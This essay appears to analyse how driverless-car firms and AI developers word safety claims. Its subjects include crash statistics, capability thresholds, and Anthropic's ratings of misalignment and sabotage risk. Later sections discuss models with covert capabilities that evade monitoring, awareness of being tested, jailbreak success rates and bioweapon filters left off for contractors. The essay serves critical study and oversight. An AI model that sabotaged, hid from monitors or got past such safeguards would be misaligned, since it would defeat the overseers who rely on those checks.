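Tesla has less evidence from Europe. According to the filing, engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries without a collision due to the software. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 3.8 collisions per million miles. People driving modern Teslas in North America had only about two per million, including milder impacts. In September 2026 Tesla announced that FSD was 4.1 times less likely than a human-driven Tesla to have a collision in Europe. This figure was based on 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres, according to Benzinga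 (2026). A count that small is compatible with FSD being anywhere from about two to eight times less likely to have a collision.

### Who reports the crashes?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Waymo uses these public reports and lets anyone download its data and repeat the analysis, which matters because its own staff wrote most of the studies. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo limits its claim to those places, but readers of a headline about "human drivers" may not notice.

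Some other features of Waymo's comparison with human drivers favour the company less than they seem to. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too. Its taxis sometimes travel empty, so fewer people are aboard to be hurt. But crashes that set off an airbag, which do not depend on the number of passengers, have fallen by the same 82%.

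Tesla keeps the crash records behind its public claims secret. It attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The reported severity of a crash can also change. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash involving one of its robotaxis as "property damage only", then amended the report to say that someone had gone to hospital (Fortune, 2026).

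In June 2026 two US senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims. The agency said it was reviewing their letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). NHTSA had earlier referred Reuters to the FTC, which declined to comment. Before approving FSD, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, compared it with the newest Teslas without it, checked how Tesla collected its data and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

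### After a software update

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions of its software. The company says that analysing each version separately would leave too few crashes to study. It says it assesses each new version before release with simulations, other tests and a safety case. The crash record later serves as a check on whether that process works.

This check takes longer to detect small failures than large ones. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles every three months. If a new version had no serious crashes in its first 14 million miles, or about four weeks, the company could show with 95% confidence that the version's serious crash rate was below the human rate. But a version that doubled Waymo's own rate would cause only one extra serious crash every 90 million miles. A month of crash records couldn't reveal that increase, so the company would have to look at milder crashes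 and near misses.

Software can also improve on one type of road and get worse on another. After a major update at the end of 2024, FSD's rate of airbag crashes fell by 43% on main city streets but rose by 17% on highways, though the rise was small enough to be due to chance. A former Tesla employee told Reuters that the distance between driver interventions rose and fell "like the stock market" with successive updates.

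A fleet's crash rate can rise without any change in the software. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% within a year. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%. The post also reports that crashes have increased faster than miles driven, but this would be evidence of a real decline in safety only after adjusting for the change in roads.

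### Cruise: one incomplete report

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, said in September 2023 that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in similar conditions.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

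Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day but did not mention it, planning instead to let officials see it in the video. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. On 24 October the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, citing the danger of the cars and the misrepresentation. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

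The crash was weak evidence against Cruise's statistics. When Cruise recalled its cars to change the software, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, far too rarely for a study of one million miles to detect. Cruise's omission of the worst part of the crash gave more reason to doubt the statistics, because the company had calculated its collision rate from its own records. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the number of crashes, but not for incomplete reporting.

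## "Does not reach the threshold" and "cannot rule out": claims about dangerous abilities

Unlike Waymo, which can count crashes, AI developers have no past cases from which to estimate how likely a model is to help someone start a pandemic. They instead test whether the model has the abilities that such a disaster would require. Each of the large companies has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does about them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

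### From a test result to a sentence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to make a known threat. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation.

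A test score rarely settles whether a model has reached such a threshold. Nobody can ask novices to make a dangerous virus, so testers use substitutes such as written questions. By 2025 the leading models outscored almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog. But a novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so someone has to judge what a high score implies about the danger. The company can then make one of three claims:

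- The model lacks the ability. To support this, the company needs tests that would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
- The company cannot rule out that the model has the ability. This requires only that the evidence against it is too weak.
- The model has the ability, but safeguards make the risk acceptable. The company has to show that users cannot easily get past the safeguards, and that thieves cannot easily steal the model and remove them.

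A company that cannot rule out an ability usually adds that its safeguards would be good enough even if the model had it.

### How good the safeguards must be

The table compares the key phrases in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with those in documents that the other four companies published in 2025.

| Company | Example of what the company tests for | What safeguards must achieve |
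|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice making a known biological threat | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Anthropic | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make weapons | A "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind | Ability to "fully automate" AI research at a competitive cost | Reduce risks to "manageable levels" |
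| Meta | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Reduce the risk to "moderate" |
| xAI | Answers to restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons | Answer fewer than one restricted query in 20 |

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But it sets no acceptable probability for it, whereas the FAA gives both a severity and a maximum probability per flight hour. "Sufficiently minimize" could therefore mean reducing the chance to one in 100 per year or to one in a million. If the event would kill 5,000 people, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year at the first probability and one death every 200 years at the second.

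OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had set "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

Of the five phrases, only xAI's contains a number, which makes it the easiest to check. It's not a strict limit, though. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. The limit also doesn't account for how much harm an answer would do.

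Some frameworks set numerical thresholds for AI research abilities. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, for several months, it lets the company make one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Numbers like this define an ability but do not set a limit on the risk from it.

Several companies also make their commitments conditional on what their rivals do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided OpenAI announces the change and remains more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind has said its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic recommends its "strong argument" standard to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone, although it expects to meet the standard for the risk of novices making biological weapons.

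### The change in 2025

Before May 2025 the companies said that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Anthropic had made this harder to claim in October 2024, when it began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. It could not make that case for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic had not concluded that the model was over the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. It therefore activated stronger protections called ASL-3, which include tighter security against theft and software that blocks dangerous answers.

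In July OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks, High in biology. It called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By the end of August, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities of this kind.

AI Lab Watch's post argues that the companies had never properly supported their earlier claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities. It finds that Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable evidence that their filters were hard to get past, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters. xAI reported that its model answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% when users tried to trick it, but the post says the model answered direct questions about making the nerve gas sarin.

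The post also criticizes the scope of the security claims. OpenAI said it had sufficiently minimized the risks but not which kinds of thieves it could stop. Anthropic said it was protected against most attackers, but it had excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before the deadline for meeting it. Readers who saw only the "most attackers" claim would not have known this. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that criminals were more likely to trick a model than to steal it. The post suggests that Anthropic could not meet the old standard.

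### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

If a company adds safeguards only after someone proves that a model is dangerous, weak evidence favours releasing the model without them. Weak evidence favours caution if the company must add safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The "cannot rule out" standard therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the model, the data and the testers. This makes sense when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. For example, if safeguards would prevent damage 100 times as great as their cost, they are worth adding whenever the chance of that damage exceeds 1%.

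"Cannot rule out" does not express a probability. A company that wants to be 99% sure before ruling something out would use the phrase whether it thought the chance was 2% or 90%. A company with poor tests could truthfully use it about a harmless model.

"Cannot rule out" is also not an estimate of how likely harm is, because harm depends on what people do with the model as well as on what it can do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, a 10% chance that a serious group tries to use it this year, a 5% chance that the group gets past the safeguards, and a 20% chance that the rest of its plan works. The chance of disaster is then one in 2,000. Proof that the model has the ability would double that to one in 1,000, but safeguards that failed half the time would raise it tenfold, to one in 200.

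OpenAI's claim about the dangerous abilities of its model Astra changed in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. In further tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI said that the model met the threshold but that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later.

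OpenAI gave specific evidence of the ability and published figures for some of the safeguards. In a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other filters might stop many of the remaining 8.5%, so that figure does not estimate how often attackers would succeed. Readers cannot work out that rate from the phrase "sufficiently minimize" either.

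The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, because OpenAI had not yet written a standard for them. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Sixteen employees and a 50% answer

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped relying mainly on yes-or-no judgments about thresholds. Under version 3 of its policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months that gives each kind of catastrophic risk an overall rating, such as "very low". The reports still discuss whether models have crossed thresholds.

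Anthropic (2026) said thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't strong evidence of high risk either. For example, a company might think there is a 50% chance that its model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would pass a test 99% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 52%. Anthropic had also supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

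Tests of AI research ability had the same problem. In its first risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, but the model already scored near the top of most of these tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

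METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found that the lowest answer the questions allowed was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as 16 who each put it at 0.1%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

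Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of these conversations. The follow-up could still bias the result, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk and so would have missed anyone who misread the question in the opposite direction. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

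METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In a trial it published in 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use their answers to rule the threshold in or out, and in one heading it referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

The reviewers' other main objection was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low because the model could not fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

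METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's report alone gave readers little reason to accept this conclusion, even though it was probably correct.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Since July 2026, either of two conditions has been enough to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The first is that its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year made training nine times as effective, a year at double speed would make it 81 times as effective.

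In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

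If the best estimate is 1.97 and errors in either direction seem equally likely, the probability that the true figure is above two is almost 50%. Anthropic's reason for suspecting an overestimate would lower that probability, but "not yet" leaves out the uncertainty.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because a company can set an early-warning threshold well below the level at which it expects a catastrophe.

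METR also assessed the company's progress up to October. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment and was giving a personal opinion.

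Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If the threshold were crossed, Anthropic's policy would require the company to get an external review of any risk report with redactions this important. METR reviewed the August report even though Anthropic had not declared the threshold crossed.

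### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

A company can also change what a threshold means. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons from whether a model could "significantly help" someone make them to whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The older wording still applies to existing kinds of these weapons.

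The new wording is more precise than "significantly help", which left readers to decide how much help was significant. The model crosses the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes could use it to design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists, whom the team would otherwise need. The harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

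The new test also seems harder to meet. Suppose a model cuts the work of a team's specialist from three years to one. Most people would call that significant help, but the model has not replaced the specialist. The same model could therefore cross the old threshold but not the new one.

Anthropic says in its changelog that the revision is meant "to better track the threat model of concern". That is a legitimate reason if the shortage of specialists is what prevents such attacks. A sceptic might instead conclude that companies move thresholds when their models reach them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts generally that a company will change a threshold if its models cross it and no harm follows, though he does not direct this at the biology wording. Anthropic could answer the suspicion by judging its current models against both versions of the threshold and publishing the results.

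The problem predates this revision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found that some companies' commitments seemed to have weakened over time without a clear justification. They point out that without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has sensibly revised a commitment or backed away from it.

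### No stated limit on risk

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on the criteria for defining risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company would accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Many frameworks relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The researchers argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot see what it is or notice when it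 rises.

These scores measure what companies have written down, not how safely they operate. A company could score badly despite taking great care, or score well on promises it then breaks. The scoring involved judgement, and most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, whose staff had helped develop the scoring standard. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, since nuclear engineers and aircraft makers have had decades to develop their methods.

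The frameworks now matter to regulators as well, because laws in California and the European Union refer to them. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 51% overall, but only 28% for analysing and evaluating risk, the category that includes risk tolerance.

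## Anthropic's risk ratings: "very low" revised to "low"

Anthropic sets no limit on acceptable risk, but since October 2025 it has publicly rated the risk that its Claude models might act against their developers' intentions (misalignment) and so contribute to a catastrophe. The table shows five of its ratings up to August 2026, all given in words.

| Date | Models | Harm that the rating covers | Rating |
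|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Mainly Claude Opus 4 | Misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | All models, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage that raises the risk of a catastrophe, including through innocent mistakes | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Misaligned actions that raise the risk of significant harm, excluding honest mistakes | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
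| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | As in April, but also covering use by governments and other AI developers | "Low" in the summary, "very low" in the body |
| August 2026 | All models up to 15 July | Misaligned actions, excluding honest mistakes | "Low" |

The ratings do not all measure the same thing. For example, a model accidentally ruining a safety experiment would have counted towards the February rating but not the April one.

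### From October to June

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) produced the first rating in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for rules that might apply to later models. They called the document a risk report instead of a safety case because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it fell below a preset level. They were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think these two points were enough, so they also examined the most important forms of sabotage one by one.

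Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates four dangers:

- sabotage by AI models: "very low but not negligible";
- automated research that moves too fast for society to handle: "very low";
- help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons: "very low but not negligible";
- help with new kinds of these weapons: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

It is unclear whether Anthropic meant "very low" to be lower than "very low but not negligible". The rating for new weapons is more informative because it shows how unsure the company is. Anthropic then summarized the risks as "low for each of our priority threat models", even though it had just rated three of the four "very low".

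In April Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk as still "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison doesn't show how much the risk rose. If "very low" means anything up to 10%, the risk could have risen from 0.5% to 9% and kept the same label. Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors made the model significantly dangerous, but it wrote that the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

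Three days later Anthropic corrected the document. In the corrected version of a hopeful passage about future risks, Anthropic claims "an achievable path to significant improvement" for "at least" the problems it had identified in Mythos Preview. According to the changelog, the passage was not about all future alignment risks. Anthropic also clarified that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Both changes narrowed a reassuring statement, and neither affected the rating.

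The wording slipped again in June. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 states that the company's assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low", while the body describes the assessment as unchanged at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic revised the card two days later to fix spelling and mislabelled charts, but the two ratings still differed.

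The same card rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "low but still not negligible" and refers readers to the February report for the reasons. That report had rated it "very low but not negligible".

### How bad, but not how likely

Anthropic gives no percentage or range for its ratings in these four documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains the first rating, "very low", in Anthropic's own terms as meaning that the models "do not pose a significant risk", a phrase that is also undefined.

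Anthropic did put a number on severity. A footnote in the February and April documents gives an example of the sabotage that concerns the company, an action that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, and sabotage would raise it to 15%. A 1% chance of that sabotage adds one in 2,000 to the chance of catastrophe, and a 10% chance adds one in 200. The IPCC's "very unlikely" would cover both the 1% and the 10% chance of sabotage, and Anthropic's wording rules out neither.

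Anthropic said in February that it assesses both the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The summary table gives one rating for each threat and does not specify which risk it describes. The two can differ greatly. For example, if a rival already sells an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, Anthropic's model may add almost no risk, even though the risk would be very high if every developer had a similar model.

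Anthropic has no past catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, but even a wide range would have shown readers whether "very low" was closer to one in 20 or to one in 20,000.

### Eleven months without a filter

In August 2026 Anthropic changed a risk rating it had published in February from "very low" to "low". The February report lists the safeguards that keep people from using Claude to make known biological weapons. They include filters that block dangerous answers as the model produces them, and manual vetting of any user Anthropic exempts from the filters.

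Anthropic's bioweapon filters had never run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic later judged that many of the vendors' checks would not have stopped even someone with basic technical training who wanted a bioweapon.

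A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so reviewers saw none of this traffic. For eleven months, no alarm could have gone off on these platforms, so the absence of alarms was not evidence of safety. In a report on the same safeguards, Anthropic had discussed how it would "continually monitor the sufficiency of our safeguards".

After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming (exercises in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers), and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 from elsewhere, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations covered material that could be used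 for both harmless and harmful purposes.

The 62 transcripts are the strongest part of this evidence because staff read every one. The sample of 30 is weaker because, by the rule of three, up to about 10% of the red-teaming transcripts, or roughly 35, could still contain misuse.

The result also depends on how often Sonnet 5 recognises a harmful conversation. Suppose there had been five such conversations outside the red-teaming exercises. If the model recognises half of harmful conversations, it would have missed all five only 3% of the time. If it recognises one in ten, it would have missed all five 59% of the time. These figures assume the misses are independent, but the model might well miss five conversations on the same topic for the same reason.

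Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It nevertheless changed the February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". It wrote that the original assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

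These statements are compatible. A homeowner who finds that the back door has been unlocked for a year may be fairly sure nobody came in and still have good reason to check the windows. In February, Anthropic assumed that its filters covered everyone it had not chosen to exempt. Learning that they had missed 50,000 people gave it less reason to trust that assumption elsewhere.

Anthropic disclosed another failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider reported that a few contractors had obtained credentials that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken a model, seen customer data or entered its core networks.

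In January 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic announced that the filters had cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026). Both figures come from tests, so neither is an estimate of how often real attackers succeed. They also apply only where the filters run. If 5% of attempts reached the model without passing through a filter, the overall success rate would be about 8.5%, nearly double the published figure, even if the filters worked as well as they did in tests.

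The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would look for similar gaps, and that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic's record is worse than its competitors' or only better documented.

### The August argument, link by link

The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), supports its misalignment rating with a formal argument made of eight numbered claims. The argument divides misalignment into kinds that Anthropic already knows about and kinds that it does not. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means that it affects a model's behaviour across many situations, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in particular ones. For each kind, as Mowshowitz sets out, the risk is a product of three factors:

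risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic has no numbers for these factors, so it fills them in with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance or expected harm | Effect of safeguards on catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
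| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely to be mitigated" |

The remaining claims apply more widely. Anthropic considers its models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act against the company undetected by its monitoring systems. It considers its list of eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe "sufficient", and it rates the risk that someone deliberately trains a model to be misaligned as "low".

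Anthropic does not use the IPCC's scale, but applying it to the row for pervasive misalignment illustrates how wide a range of risk the wording allows. On that scale, "very unlikely" means 0–10%. The scale has no "somewhat likely", but "likely" means 66–100%, so safeguards would fail to prevent between 0% and 34% of the harm. Multiplying the top of each range gives 3.4%, or about one in 29. Values of 0.1% and 5% also fall within these ranges, and they give one in 20,000, which is nearly 700 times lower. On the American intelligence scale, where "very unlikely" starts at 5% and "likely" stops at 80%, the product would be between 1% and 9%.

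None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The calculation leaves out the middle factor, because a misaligned model might do little harm even without safeguards. It also uses "likely" where Anthropic wrote "somewhat likely", which is weaker and would raise the upper limit.

#### Claims that fail together

Four lines of evidence support "very unlikely" in that row, though Anthropic draws a weaker conclusion from each one. From experience with earlier models and tests of the current models' behaviour, it concludes that severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". From experiments in which researchers tried to train misaligned models and a review of how it trained the current ones, it concludes that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

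Weak lines of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is misaligned, and each line of evidence alone would reduce this to 25%, four independent lines would together reduce it to about 1%. But if a model with strong covert capabilities could have passed all four checks, the checks share a weakness, and together they may be hardly more convincing than one. Rasmussen's team would have called this a common mode failure. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false.

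Anthropic has some evidence that the models lack these capabilities. The June system card reports that Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview on two tests of evading monitoring, though it came close after testers improved its instructions or trained it further. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. Mythos 5 showed more awareness of being tested than earlier models did. Anthropic thought this "unlikely" to have significantly undermined its conclusions, and in August it listed as a limitation of its argument that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

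Mowshowitz rejects the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment. If the misalignment is still unknown, he argues, it has already escaped detection, so the company is unlikely to have dealt with it. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter:

| | Models lack covert capabilities | Models have them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 90% | 10% |
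| Chance of unknown pervasive misalignment | 1% | 20% |
| Share of harm that safeguards prevent | 80% | 10% |

Averaged over both columns, the chance of misalignment is 2.9% and safeguards prevent 73% of the harm. Multiplying 2.9% by the remaining 27% gives 0.8%. This is too low because misalignment is far more common in the right-hand column, where safeguards hardly work. Multiplying within each column before adding gives the correct figure, 2%. When misalignment exists, safeguards prevent only 32% of the harm, which is too little to describe as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

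Anthropic could answer that its wording already allows for this, because its claim about pervasive misalignment is weaker than its claims about the other kinds. Mowshowitz concedes that "somewhat likely" is not a strong promise.

He also disputes that the list of eight dangers is sufficient. Anthropic built its defences with those eight in mind, so their success against the eight is weak evidence that they would stop a ninth that nobody has thought of. Lewis and colleagues similarly wrote that no set of event trees for a reactor can be complete.

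The August wording is still more careful than some of Anthropic's earlier wording. In April the company had concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", an absolute claim about things that, by definition, nobody has observed. Its reasoning was that its tests would probably have detected a consistently misaligned model, which supports calling such propensities unlikely but not ruling them out. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, examined this reasoning. It did not consider the tests critical at that stage, because it thought models as capable as Mythos were unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

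### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" but said its arguments "likely still support" the older rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which AI models behaved unexpectedly during tests. The Next Web interpreted the change as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence.

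The incidents were new evidence, though, about how far to trust the argument. Let *p* be the risk if the argument is sound, *q* the risk if it is not, and *f* the chance of argument failure. The overall risk is then:

(1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × *q*

Suppose that *p* is 0.1% and *q* is 5%. If the company thinks there is a 2% chance that its argument is wrong, the overall risk is about 0.2%. If surprising incidents raise that chance to 10%, the overall risk triples to about 0.6%, although the argument has not changed. Most of the risk now comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A company in this position should raise its rating even if it still expects the argument to hold.

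Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating and says he would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted all the main claims. He also points out that Anthropic could hardly have reached "very low" by its own reasoning, because it rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and the total risk cannot be lower than that.

That objection assumes that "low" and "very low" are separate grades. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" includes "very unlikely". If Anthropic's "low" includes "very low" in the same way, there is no contradiction. Anthropic seemed to use the word this way in February, when it described three "very low" risks and one "low" risk collectively as "low". The summary of the June system card may be another example. But if "low" always included "very low", readers could not have concluded from the August change that anything had got worse.

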